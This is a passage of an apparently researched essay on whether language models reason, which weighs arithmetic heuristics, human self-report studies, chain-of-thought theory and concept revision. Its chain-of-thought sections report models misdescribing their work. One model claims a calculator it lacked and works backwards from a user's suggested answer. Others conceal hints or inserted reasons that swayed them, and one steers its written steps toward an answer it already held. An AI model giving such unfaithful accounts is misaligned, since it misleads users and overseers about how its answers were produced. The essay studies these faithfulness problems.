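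On the sum (4+17)*2+7, Claude Opus 4.5 had 21, then 42, then 49 in its J-space at successive layers. So it might be able to report truthfully that it passed through 21 and still misdescribe how it got 21 from 4 and 17. The method can't show whether "near 92" or "ends in 5" lies outside the J-space, because it covers only concepts that a single token expresses. Swapping number words also worked poorly. A direct test would be to ask a model which totals it used, swap 21 for another number inside it, and see whether its answer and its account change together.

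### How people explain their own answers

People also give false accounts of how they reached an answer. The classic evidence is in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one of their studies, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers preferred the one on the far right by almost four to one. When asked for their reasons, none mentioned its position, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

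Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked what caused their behaviour often don't look inward. They pick a plausible cause using theories they share with the people around them. This is why outsiders who only hear a description of the situation tend to give the same explanations as the people who were in it. A model's claim that it carried the 1 closely resembles these explanations, since both describe what usually leads to such a response.

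The closest human parallel in arithmetic comes from Siegler and Stern's (1998) study of second graders, *Conscious and unconscious strategy discoveries*. They used problems such as 18+5−5, which a child can solve by adding and subtracting or by noticing that the fives cancel. On each trial, they inferred the child's method from the solution time and also asked how the child had solved the problem. Almost 90% of the children used the shortcut before they reported it. When every trial used a problem of this kind, 80% reported the shortcut within five trials of first using it. Since they could describe it so soon afterwards, a lack of vocabulary doesn't explain why they hadn't reported it earlier.

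Other reports are reliable. Solution times suggested that the students Geary and Wiley tested gave accurate reports. In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon tried to explain the difference by arguing that people report accurately what they are attending to or have just attended to. When people are asked for reasons, or about something they never attended to, they have to infer an answer and may get it wrong. Someone multiplying 24 by 36 in her head can report her partial products, but not how she remembered that 4 times 6 is 24. With practice, people can carry out a process without attending to any of its steps.

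If the J-space plays a role in models like that of attention in people, the same advice should apply to them. We should expect better reports of intermediate results than of the quick calculations that produce them. Claude 3.5 Haiku's two-digit addition is probably in the latter group, so asking the model how it did it invites a guess. (The equivalent of thinking aloud would be text written before the answer, which raises separate problems.)

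The children's reports, however, came to match their behaviour after a few more problems, which suggests that using the shortcut eventually made them aware of it. The experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku showed no similar change, but the researchers did not test for one by giving the model a series of sums.

### What follows from a false account

People take the model's false claim that it carried the 1 to show that it lacks self-knowledge, that we can't trust what it tells us about itself, or that it doesn't reason. The evidence supports some of these conclusions much better than others.

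The model misdescribed its method, so its self-knowledge on this point was poor, whatever the cause. This doesn't establish that it can't access the information. Training raised Qwen3-8B's score on one kind of question about itself from 5% to 64%, although the training may have created some of that access instead of revealing it.

The evidence against the model's testimony is stronger. If the model would describe column addition whatever its circuits did, we can't use its description to find out what they did. This matters for the debunking argument, which assumes that nothing else supports the claim that a model reasons on a task. A defender of that claim might have cited the model's clear explanation of its steps as additional support, but the explanation provides none for 36+59.

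But this does not apply to everything that models say about themselves. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measured whether a model's explanations helped other models predict its behaviour. They helped for every model tested, raising accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and for the best models they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. However, an explanation can be useful for prediction without accurately describing how the model got its answer. "I carried the 1" would rightly lead you to expect correct answers to other sums. It would also lead you to expect mistakes mainly in sums with a carry, but GPT-J's errors of ten showed no such pattern.

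Testing explanations is also difficult. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that the same model can give different answers and explanations when run twice on the same input, and that asking for an explanation may change the decision. Asking only after the model has answered keeps the request from affecting that answer, but the answer and explanation can still vary between runs.

The conclusion that the model doesn't reason follows only if we also assume that a reasoner can describe her reasoning correctly. The children are a counterexample. A child who sees that the fives cancel has understood something about the problem, even on trials before she can say so. A sceptic can't answer this by pointing out that she could soon say it, because her later report didn't change what she had done earlier.

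A sceptic could instead treat the false account as evidence that the model doesn't reason, without claiming that reasoning requires a true one. This works only if a model that doesn't reason is more likely to give that account than one that does. But any model that learned from human text would probably explain 36+59 by carrying the 1, whether it added in columns, combined two estimates or had memorised the answer, so the explanation doesn't help us tell these cases apart. For the same reason, a true account would be weak evidence that the model reasons unless the account depended on the model's internal state.

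The most demanding account of reasoning doesn't support the inference from misdescription to a lack of reasoning either. Under Boghossian's Taking Condition, the steps the model listed weren't its reasons, because they didn't lead it to 95. That shows only that the model didn't reason in the way it described. Boghossian would also deny that it reasoned at all, but he would say the same of any machine, including one that reported its method perfectly.

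### The complaint about imperfect reporters

In *The “humans are imperfect reporters too” defense*, a May 2026 post on the statistics blog hosted at Columbia University, Jessica calls it bad logic to argue that we can't demand accurate self-reports from AI systems when people don't give them either. People and machines may describe their reasoning in similar ways, she argues, but we have no solid reason to think that similar processes produce those descriptions.

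She also argues that we have words like "reasoning" and "belief" partly because we can feel the difference between thinking something through and going through the motions. People can assume that others share this inner experience, even when they describe it badly. If we judge a machine only by its outputs, we leave out the experience that gave these words their meaning.

A commenter replied that even if machines have no emotions or subjective experience, he saw no reason to deny that they reason, since reasoning seems separable from the other two. Jessica answered that she wasn't asking people to stop using such words where they help, but that applying them to AI is awkward because it separates parts of their meaning that have always gone together.

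Her first objection succeeds against anyone who argues that models and people misreport in similar ways and therefore think in similar ways. But the defence doesn't depend on that similarity. A single person who reasons but misdescribes how they did it refutes the general rule that a false report means no reasoning, just as one human case was enough in the parity argument about heuristics.

The best answer to her second objection is that the feeling of really thinking is a kind of self-report, and it can be wrong. The shoppers presumably felt that they were judging the stockings on their merits. Siegler and Stern's children had a real insight before they were aware of it. So even if we learned the word "reasoning" from how thinking feels, the feeling isn't a reliable test of when people reason. Someone who still insists that reasoning must include the feeling can exclude language models,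 but the false story about the carried 1 doesn't support that conclusion, since a true story wouldn't have shown that the model had the feeling.

Her complaint does apply to anyone who excuses a model's reports by pointing to human fallibility and then goes on trusting them. Like the students' reports, a model's account of its arithmetic needs an independent check, which can be made against the model's circuits or its errors. The one account here that researchers have compared with a circuit did not match it.

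## Whether the reasoning takes place in the written chain of thought

Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the 1 came after its answer, but steps that a model writes before its answer can affect that answer. This allows another reply to the debunking argument.

Suppose someone multiplies 47 by 86 on paper. She remembers that 7 times 6 is 42, writes the 2, carries the 4 and goes on to the next digit. Even if she recalls each of these facts without working anything out, she is doing long multiplication, because she uses the facts in the right order and writes down what she will need later. According to the relocation reply, a model that writes out its steps is in the same position. Heuristics may produce each token within a forward pass, but the reasoning takes place across the tokens, so finding heuristics inside one pass doesn't show that the model isn't reasoning.

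The reply that models reason in their written chain of thought doesn't help with 36+59 when a model answers at once, because the model writes no steps. For longer problems, the reply needs evidence that writing steps lets a model do things it can't do in a single pass, and that its answers depend on what it writes.

### What a fixed number of layers can't do

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, describe how a model writes with two formulas:

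f⁰(x) = x

fᵏ⁺¹(x) = fᵏ(x) · f(fᵏ(x))

Here x is the question, the dot means "followed by", and f is the model, which takes a text and returns one token. After k passes, the model's input is the question plus the k tokens it has written.

For example, a ball starts under the third of five cups, and someone swaps cups 3 and 5, then 1 and 5, then 2 and 4, then 1 and 4. A model that writes the ball's position after each swap writes 5, 1, 1, 4. For each step, it needs only the previous position and the next swap. There are five positions and ten possible swaps, so a memorised table of 50 entries covers every step. With that table, the model could follow the ball through a thousand swaps, as long as it kept its place in the list of swaps.

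A model that has to answer at once must process all the swaps within a fixed number of layers. It doesn't need a layer for every swap, because it could combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. Eight swaps take three such rounds and a thousand take ten. But the number of rounds still grows with the list, so a long enough list would need more rounds than the layers can carry out.

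Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proved in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't evaluate arithmetic expressions or solve sets of linear equations of every length without writing out steps, unless its size grows faster than any polynomial in the length. Their arithmetic wraps round at a prime number, so every number fits in one token. A transformer with five layers and a fixed width can, however, write out a correct solution to an arithmetic expression of any length, one operation at a time. Each written token carries a result from the last layer back to the first, so the network's effective depth grows with the number of steps. Answering directly is hard because of how much of the work has to happen in sequence, rather than the total amount of work.

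Feng and colleagues also trained transformers on these two tasks and two others. Models that answered directly mostly stayed below 60% accuracy. Models that saw enough worked solutions learned to write them and also did well on longer problems.

Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much a given number of written steps adds, where n is the length of the input:

| Number of written steps | What transformers can do |
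|---|---|
| None | Only problems that a fixed number of layers can solve in parallel |
| About log n | Little more, and no known reasoning problem where the steps help |
| About n | Follow any process with a fixed number of states, such as the five cups |
| About n² | Tell whether a chain of one-way links connects two points in a network |
| Any polynomial in n | Every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

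Newer theoretical work is consistent with this. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results still put transformers without written steps in TC⁰, the class in the first row. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) builds on Merrill and Sabharwal's finding that a transformer can reproduce t steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, with about t written steps.

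These results rest on assumptions about TC⁰ that most experts accept but nobody has proved. They show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Some of the proofs let the model store numbers more precisely as the text gets longer, whereas real models, as *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) points out, use a fixed precision. A limit on problems of unlimited length also doesn't prevent a model with dozens of layers from following ten swaps in one pass. In practice, models fail well within these theoretical limits, as Gemini 3 Pro did on many of Redwood Research's two-hop and three-hop questions.

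Heuristics inside one forward pass don't limit what a model could do over many passes, but the theory can't show that real models use their written steps this way.

### Evidence that answers depend on the steps

Researchers test this by altering the chain of thought. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues let a 175-billion-parameter model write a few sentences before answering multiple-choice questions. In one question, 30% of people own a TV and 24% of those own at least four. The model multiplied the two and chose 7.2%. When the researchers changed the 24% to 20% in the model's written steps, it calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%.

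They did this across eight sets of questions, and in a separate test they cut the text off after each sentence and made the model answer. In this table, a sensitivity of 0 means that the answer never changed wherever they intervened, and 1 means that it always did:

| Questions | Accuracy without steps | Accuracy with steps | Sensitivity to cutting | Sensitivity to mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
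| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Logic questions (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Lanham and colleagues found that the model relied on its written steps most for algebra, where it did badly without them. On easy science questions, its answer was usually fixed before it wrote anything. On logic questions, the steps changed answers without improving them. Larger models relied less on their steps for most tasks, presumably because they could do more in a single pass. The model did about as well with paraphrased steps, so the exact wording mattered little.

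Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, studied much longer chains of thought. They took ten difficult mathematics problems that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and collected one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The solutions averaged 144 sentences. For a given sentence S, they made the model continue 100 times with S in place and 100 times from the point just before it, and kept those of the second group in which it wrote something with a different meaning. They then compared the answers:

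importance(S) = D[ p(answer without S) ‖ p(answer with S) ]

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Sentences that stated a plan or expressed doubt about earlier steps mattered most. Calculations mattered less, apparently because the model would have done them anyway once it had the plan.

One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model began with the rule that each base-16 digit takes four binary digits, which gives 20. For this question the rule is only a heuristic, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which has three digits. In sentence 13 the model switched to converting the number to decimal, which gave 419,430 and then 19 binary digits. It noted the conflict with 20, rechecked its arithmetic and explained that leading zeros don't count. Its chance of ending up with the right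 answer had been falling for several sentences and rose sharply at sentence 13. The written steps corrected the heuristic's answer, as we would expect if the relocation reply is right.

Removing a single sentence from a chain of thought can make its content seem less important than it is, because the model may write the same idea again. *Thought Branches* (2025) reports that reasoning models often do this a few sentences later, and proposes measuring what happens when the idea is absent from the whole chain. Bogdan and colleagues call their study preliminary, and its main analysis covers only 20 solutions.

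Adding text to a model's chain of thought can also have a large effect on its answer. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted sentences there such as "I should avoid Lincoln". DeepSeek-R1's rate of giving its usual answer fell from 99.7% to 26.4% when the inserted reason was extreme, and to 43.6% when it was plausible. The model seldom mentioned the inserted reason when it explained its answer.

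### Steps that lead backwards from the answer

An answer can depend on written steps that don't come from working on the problem. Lindsey and colleagues traced three cases in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one, the model needed the square root of 0.64, and the attribution graph shows that it really did compute the square root of 64, as its written solution implied. In another, it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't work out directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, though it had none, and the graph contains no sign of a calculation. (Because the graph is incomplete, the researchers can't rule one out.)

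In the remaining case, the model needed the same cosine, but the user said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. Because the next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, the model divided 4 by 5 and wrote that the cosine was 0.8. When the researchers suppressed the features for the 4, for the 5 or for dividing by 5, the model moved away from 0.8. When they changed the user's suggested answer, the model wrote steps that led to the new one. In the square-root case, it got 8 for the square root of 64 whatever answer the user suggested.

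Altering the 0.8 might well change the final answer, in which case the kind of test that Lanham and colleagues used wouldn't show that this chain is a rationalisation. In long multiplication, the written digits matter because they come from the numbers being multiplied. Here the suggested answer determined the step, so the written solution is a rationalisation even if the final answer depends on it.

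Other researchers have looked for such cases without examining the model's internals. According to *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024), Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models can take an answer from superficial cues in the prompt and then write steps that rationalise it. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with hints that pointed to wrong answers. According to *Reasoning for No Reason*, the hints swayed the models, but the models often did not mention the hints in their chains of thought.

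How often a model acknowledges hints depends on how researchers measure it. In Chen's study, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint in 39% of the answers that the hint had influenced. *Lie to Me* (2026) repeated the test and found a rate of 74.8%. It suggests that the rate was higher because its hints were more explicit and its criteria for an acknowledgment were broader, and that the model may also have changed in the meantime. Even in that test, about a quarter of the influenced answers did not mention the hint.

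These results show that a chain of thought can leave out something that determined the answer, but not that the steps usually do nothing. A hint gives the model an easy way to answer without solving the problem, and most problems don't come with one. A student who glances at the answer key may write a solution to fit it, but that doesn't show how she solves problems without one.

### Text without meaning

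If models can do as well with meaningless text, the extra tokens might help rather than the steps written in them. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a small transformer to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero when each digit is summed separately, without carrying. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three do, because 1+7+2 and 0+3+7 both come to 10, which counts as 0. On the hardest lists, the model failed when it had to answer immediately, but was 100% accurate when it produced a row of dots first.

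The dots give the model extra positions to compute in. At each dot, it can add one pair of items and then look for a third item that completes the sum. It can process all the pairs at the same time, so this needs few layers. Tracking the ball under the cups is different, because each position of the ball depends on the one before. Only the written token passes from the last layer of one forward pass to the first layer of the next, and a dot is always the same, so it can't carry the ball's position forward. Pfau and colleagues explain that dots make the computation wider but not deeper, and that transformers using them stay within TC⁰.

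The model also had to learn from examples that broke the puzzle into parallel parts. Worked solutions in which later steps depended on earlier ones, as in ordinary reasoning, weren't enough. When Lanham and colleagues replaced their model's steps with dots, its accuracy didn't improve.

Larger models seem to be better at this. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that frontier-scale models carry out several steps of a problem while producing dots or counting. Researchers could read intermediate values from the models' internal activity at those tokens, and interventions confirmed that this activity influenced the answers. This weakens the claim that the reasoning takes place in the text, since the text here is only dots or counting. It doesn't support the claim that there is no reasoning, because the models still compute and use intermediate results, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with Texas.

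Stechly, Kambhampati and colleagues make a stronger case against written steps in *Beyond Semantics* (2025). They trained models on 50,000 mazes, each paired with a written record of how A*, a standard search algorithm, explores it. The strict format let them check automatically whether the records a model produced were valid. A related paper, *Position* (2025), reports that models trained on mazes paired with other mazes' records found paths about as well as models trained on correct records, and did worse only when the training data mixed the two. The paper suggests that the models need a consistent pattern to imitate and that the meaning of the records may be irrelevant.

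This is good evidence that a chain can look like a search without the model using it as one. But a model that has seen only irrelevant records is likely to learn to ignore them, while one whose steps are useful in training may learn to use them. *Position* also argues that later training is unlikely to make the steps valid, because most methods reward only the final answer. However, rewarding the answer also rewards any steps that help the model reach it. There is no such pressure when the steps don't help, as with the easy science questions.

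### Testing a step can change how the model uses it

Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's CoT*, found a problem with the tests of whether a model reasons in its written chain of thought. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, sums of two three-digit numbers. For 111+435, the model writes that 111+400 is 511, that 511+30 is 541 and that 541+5 is 546. They changed 511+30 to 611+30 and checked whether the model then wrote 641. Averaged over all the steps they altered, the model followed the change 39.3% of the time. At one of the last steps, where it only had to copy the sum, it copied the altered sum half the time and wrote the correct one the other half.

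This suggests that the model often ignored its written steps. But the researchers suspected that it was detecting the change and compensating for it. They repeated the test on one step while forcing the attention layers to move information as they do on unaltered sums. The model then followed the altered digit 73.3% of the time, compared with 21.1% when its attention was free to adjust. When they forced attention patterns from other altered sums instead, the figure was 14.7%, so freezing attention alone didn't cause the rise. Apparently the model normally relies on the step much more than the first test suggested.

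When the researchers let the model go on writing after a change, it usually noticed the error and said so. They read 60 of these continuations:

| What the model did after the altered step | Share |
|---|---|
| Pointed out the error and corrected it | 73.3% |
| Carried the error through to a wrong answer | 3.3% |
| Added a step that made the error harmless, such as 252+500−325 | 10.0% |
| Gave the right answer although its steps led elsewhere | 13.3% |

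Kang and colleagues count the last two rows as justification, because the model seems to be steering towards an answer it already has. Even the corrections are ambiguous, since the model may change a step only because it conflicts with that answer. They compare this to a person asked to show her work for 4+7, who may remember the 11 and then write steps that justify it but didn't produce it.

On the other hand, a person who finds 611 in her working where she expects 511 will correct it because she has another way of checking the number, not because she ignores her working. The model may also have another way of checking three-digit sums, since it can probably estimate the total in a single pass. Such sums are therefore an unfavourable test for the relocation reply. A fairer test would use problems that the model can't solve without writing, so that it has no ready answer to steer towards.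 Kang and colleagues suspect that rationalisation would still occur on such problems, because each step remains easy.

### Whether heuristics choose the steps

Even if a model uses the steps it writes, it may have to choose what each step will be. Long multiplication has a fixed order of steps, but a word problem does not, and the model makes each choice in forward passes that may rely on heuristics. A sceptic can therefore say that the written chain is only a series of rough guesses.

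In *First Heuristic Then Rational*, Aoki, Kudo and colleagues (2024) tested how models choose which facts to use. In one of their problems, Peggy has 5 apples, Walter has 2 more than Peggy, Judy's mother has 3 fewer than Peggy, and Judy has 2 more than Walter. The question is how many apples Judy has. Walter has 7, so Judy has 9. The fact about Judy's mother is irrelevant, but it contains the name in the question. When the researchers added a distractor of this kind to school word problems, GPT-4 used it in 35.5% of them, compared with 21.1% for a distractor without the name. For Google's PaLM 2, the figures were 57.9% and 18.4%.

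Aoki and colleagues then built five-step problems, gave the models the correct steps up to a certain point, and offered a relevant fact and a tempting distractor as the next step. Far from the answer, the models usually picked the distractor more often than chance. Nearer the answer, they picked the relevant fact more often, and this trend was clearest in PaLM 2 and GPT-4. They conclude that models can look only a few steps ahead and fall back on surface cues when the goal is further away.

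The result supports the sceptic's view of the early steps and the defender's view of the later ones. It also weakens the comparison with long multiplication, because someone who multiplies on paper doesn't choose her next step by whether a digit looks familiar. But a person facing an unfamiliar problem often begins with a guess, and whether she solves it depends on how well she recognises a bad guess.

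Checking can make a heuristic much more reliable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a problem takes ten steps and a heuristic gets each step right 80% of the time. Without checks, the chance of getting all ten right is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Now suppose the model reviews each choice, rejects nine out of ten wrong ones, never rejects a right one, and tries again after a rejection. Each step it keeps is then right with probability 0.8/(0.8 + 0.02), or about 98%, and the chance of ten right steps is about 78%. The check can itself be a heuristic. But checking doesn't help if the cue that made a wrong step attractive also makes it look right on review.

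Written steps make such checks possible because the model can reread a guess after writing more. That happened with the base-16 number, where the model reached 19 by a route that didn't use the four-digit rule and so could expose its error. Aoki and colleagues asked for the shortest solution, which discourages a model from trying an approach and then abandoning it. Their models also date from 2023 and early 2024, before developers trained models to write long chains of thought. Researchers could give a newer model the same apple problems and let it plan in writing, then remove the planning sentences and see whether it goes back to choosing facts by name.

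## Revising the concept of reasoning instead of withdrawing it

When psychologists found that adults do small sums by several methods, they changed their account of how adults add and went on saying that adults can add. Someone who learns that a language model adds by combining rough rules could likewise keep the claim that it reasons and change their account of how it does so, or they could change what they mean by "reason". Scientists often revise their concepts after a discovery, but people also do it to avoid losing an argument, so we need a way to tell the two apart.

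### Five things to do with the word

Suppose someone says "this model reasons about arithmetic" of Claude 3.5 Haiku, because it gets two-digit sums right in a single pass. After reading about the two paths, they could do any of these things with the word "reasons":

| Option | What happens to "this model reasons about arithmetic" |
|---|---|
| Keep the concept unchanged | It is as disputed as before, with less evidence in its favour |
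| Narrow it to certain procedures, such as working in ordered steps | It is false of single-pass answers, but may be true when the model writes out steps |
| Split it into several abilities | It is incomplete until someone names the ability |
| Make it a matter of degree | It is true to some extent, which someone has to measure |
| Drop it for machines | It gives way to a description such as "the model adds by combining an estimate with a last digit" |

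Keeping the concept of reasoning unchanged is harder than it sounds, because philosophers already disagreed about what reasoning requires. Most people had never needed to decide whether combining an exact last digit with an estimate counts as reasoning.

Splitting the concept of reasoning into separate abilities gives a more informative answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku can use a sum as an intermediate result, as it did with (4+5)*3, but it described its own method wrongly. People who can use intermediate results can often describe their method correctly too, so the word "reasons" can cover both abilities in people without trouble.

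Treating reasoning as a matter of degree requires a scale, because without one "it reasons to some extent" applies to a pocket calculator as well as a mathematician. If we stop using the word for machines, we avoid that problem, but we lose an easy way to compare a model with a person, and we have to explain why the word still applies to people who answer by similar shortcuts.

### Tiers of understanding

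Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, divide the concept of understanding into parts and rank them. They take understanding to be a matter of seeing how things are connected and distinguish it from abstract reasoning, so their scheme applies to reasoning only by analogy.

The lowest of their three tiers is conceptual understanding, in which a model connects different appearances of the same thing. Researchers at Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When they fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model said it was the bridge. The next tier is understanding the state of the world, in which a model connects such features into facts and, in the best case, updates those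 facts, as Othello-GPT updates its representation of the board.

A model has principled understanding, the highest tier, when a compact circuit replaces a collection of memorised facts. The main example is the small modular-addition network that Goldstein and Levinstein also cite, which replaced memorised sums with a general method. Its training penalised large weights, which favours compact solutions, and it learned to add by rotating around a circle, as in the Clock algorithm. On one circle, the numbers next to the right answer score almost as highly as it does. So the network uses five circles, each with a different speed of rotation, and only the right answer scores highly on all of them.

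Beckmann and Queloz think that this is a real achievement, but that language models seldom rely on such a circuit alone. They describe a "motley mix" of mechanisms, from memorised text to general principles, running at once with little central control. The output is like the verdict of a huge committee whose members differ greatly in expertise and rarely talk to each other. As evidence, they also cite Merullo and colleagues, who measured how much a model's average error rises when its weights change slightly. The error rises a lot when the weights serve many inputs, and very little when they serve only a few. Removing the weights that serve only a few inputs stopped the model from reciting memorised text but left most of its logical reasoning intact.

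Beckmann and Queloz think this mix makes models deeply different from people. They accept that people also use shortcuts and parallel processes, but argue that people can override a shortcut and that people look for a few principles that explain many facts. They conclude that we can't trust a model as we would trust a person who had understood, because the model's success doesn't reveal whether it used a principle or many shortcuts.

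But running in parallel can't be what separates the two cases, because the five circles also run in parallel, and each alone leaves several candidates, much as "ends in 5" does for 36+59. The small network ranks in the top tier because one formula covers every sum. On the same test, GPT-J would rank high if it adds by turning clock hands, as Kantamneni and Tegmark propose, and much lower if it relies on the thousands of narrow rules that Nikankin and colleagues describe. Beckmann and Queloz also suggest that the paths in Claude 3.5 resemble human carrying, because one path finds the last two digits of the total. The comparison is loose, because a feature for "ends in 95" represents the right result but doesn't show that anything was carried.

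Their picture of people may also be too flattering. They illustrate the search for a few principles by quoting Einstein on the grand aim of science. Buckner would object that this compares a model's ordinary performance with people at their best. The students Geary and Wiley tested used a mixture of methods for one-digit sums and seemed content with it. The ability to override a shortcut is a better basis for the contrast, because ordinary adults have it and researchers can test for it in a model.

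Beckmann and Queloz draw a distinction that helps split the concept of reasoning. A model has crystallised understanding if it learned a principle in training, and fluid understanding if it can find a new one while working on a problem. They take the ARC-AGI puzzles, in which a solver has to infer a rule from a few examples, as the main test of fluid understanding, and say that language models typically find them harder than people do. That is no longer true of the first version of the test. The ARC Prize Foundation verified a score of 97.5% on it for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. The score alone doesn't show how the model found the rules, but critics who say that models merely combine templates learned in training now have to explain how a model could achieve it.

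### Modest inflationism

Grzankowski and colleagues reach a similar position, which they call modest inflationism, by considering how people talk. Inflationism is the view that some attributions of mental states to language models are correct. Their version is modest because it covers only states that can be understood in undemanding terms.

Grzankowski and colleagues treat the fact that so many people attribute beliefs and desires to models as evidence, though not conclusive evidence, about what those concepts mean. They compare the case to the concept of a plant. Biologists corrected the everyday concept by ruling that kelp isn't a plant, but everyday usage still helped to show which natural group the word should refer to. The group of all green plants fits better than a narrower one that leaves out many of the things people had always called plants. Someone looking for a scientific account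 of belief should likewise prefer one that makes sense of common attributions, unless there is a good reason to call them mistakes. They say that giving up the everyday concept of belief might have been justified if the debunking arguments had succeeded completely.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave an undemanding account of belief. On his view, believing something means having an internal state with that content and the right causal role, which is to combine with desires to produce behaviour. Grzankowski and colleagues call such a state an "F-belief". Human belief may involve more, such as self-awareness or emotion, so Fodor's account could be wrong or incomplete for people. Even then, a model with F-beliefs would have a real but minimal kind of mental state.

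The obvious objection is that this is trivial, because if "belief" means whatever meets Fodor's conditions, any system that meets them has beliefs. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that the conditions aren't arbitrary, because they pick out an objective kind of state that belongs to the larger family of mental states. This reply depends on having a way to tell a real kind from an arbitrary list, and they don't offer one.

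They also point out that whether a system has a mental state depends a lot on how finely we define that state. People feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts their beliefs. If that discomfort is part of belief, a system without it has no beliefs, but if making simple assertions or choosing between actions is enough, a chess computer has beliefs.

Modest inflationism doesn't directly justify the claim that a model reasons about arithmetic. Grzankowski and colleagues class rational deliberation, consciousness and moral agency as demanding states, and are cautious about attributing them. But they allow lower bounds, which are minimal conditions for having a given type of state. A defender of model reasoning could therefore propose a kind of reasoning that is less demanding than deliberation, as Buckner did for inference in animals, and would then have to show that its conditions aren't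 an arbitrary list.

### Carnap's criteria

In 1950 the philosopher Rudolf Carnap offered a way to judge such proposals. He used the word "explication" for replacing a vague concept with a more exact one, and thought that a replacement can't be true or false, only more or less satisfactory. The new concept should apply in most of the cases where people used the old one, though it may differ in some. It should have exact rules of use and be fruitful, meaning that we can use it to state many general laws. It should also be as simple as the other three requirements permit.

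His example was "fish". People once used the word for animals that live in water, including whales. Zoologists replaced this concept with a narrower one, roughly cold-blooded animals with backbones that have gills throughout life. The new concept excludes whales, but the animals it covers have far more in common than animals that live in water do, so it supports many more generalisations.

The zoologists changed the concept after learning about whales, so revising a concept after an awkward discovery is not in itself illegitimate. It is illegitimate when the new definition's only use is to protect a verdict. A critic does this by saying that real reasoning means solving new word problems and then, when a model solves them, that it means solving them without heuristics. A defender does it by answering every failure with a lower standard until the model meets it. To rule out both, we can ask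 whether the new concept applies to people by the same rule, whether it predicts anything besides the case that prompted it, and whether a system could fail to meet it. The last two tests follow from Carnap's demands for fruitfulness and exactness. The first comes partly from his demand for similarity, since people are the clearest cases of reasoning, and partly from fairness.

### Two revisions put to the test

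The first proposal, from the sceptic, is that reasoning means working through a problem in ordered steps, where each step uses the result of an earlier one. Claude 3.5 Haiku's single-pass answer to 36+59 doesn't qualify under this definition.

Applied to people, the rule counts an adult as reasoning if she works out 36+59 by adding 60 to 36 and taking away 1, but not if she says at once that 3+4 is 7. It counts a fire commander as reasoning when he imagines how his plan would go, but not when he recognises a type of fire. A sceptic who accepts these verdicts is consistent. The rule also predicts that problems with more steps will be harder and that changing an intermediate result will change the answer. A model could fail such a test, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it worked backwards to a cosine from the answer the user suggested. It could also pass if it writes out steps and its answer depends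 on them.

This revision is legitimate as long as sceptics stick to it when a model passes the test it sets. They would be unfairly changing the test if they added that heuristics must not choose the steps, unless they said the same of people whose hunches suggest what to try next. The main drawback is that the revised concept departs from the old one, because most of what we call expert judgment would no longer count as reasoning.

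A defender could propose a less demanding concept of reasoning instead. Under this concept, a system reasons about a type of problem if it reaches answers by combining partial results, the rules that produce those results apply to many different problems, and changing a partial result changes the answer accordingly.

By this rule, an adult who remembers that 4+3 is 7 isn't reasoning. Practising 4+3 doesn't speed up 4+2, which suggests that she doesn't apply one rule to both sums. The model isn't reasoning either when it looks up that 6 plus 9 ends in 5. But both are reasoning when they combine partial results, as the adult does when she works out 36+59 in stages and the model does when it combines the 5 with an estimate near 92.

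Lindsey and colleagues' experiments with 36+59 and with the journal *Polymer* fit the proposal, but they don't count as predictions because they helped to suggest it. A new prediction would be that suppressing the "6 plus 9" feature also spoils the last digit of 16+89 and 46+29 but doesn't affect 41+32. If only 36+59 went wrong, the model would seem to have a separate entry for each sum, and it would fail the proposal's test for reasoning. A version of Block's machine would also fail, because changing one of its stored conversations doesn't affect the others.

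The lean concept is vaguer than the sceptic's, because "many different problems" has no exact threshold. Measuring how many problems each rule serves would make it more exact by turning it into a matter of degree. Both concepts count a pocket calculator as reasoning about sums, the sceptic's because a calculator that carries from one digit to the next follows ordered steps. Either side could add that the system must have learned its rules, but this condition would be ad hoc if it only excluded calculators. It should also be useful in some other way, for instance by helping to predict different errors in systems that learned their rules and systems that someone programmed.

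### What changes for test scores

In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, the psychologist Samuel Messick treats validity as a judgment about the conclusions people draw from scores. A test can therefore be good evidence for one conclusion but not for another.

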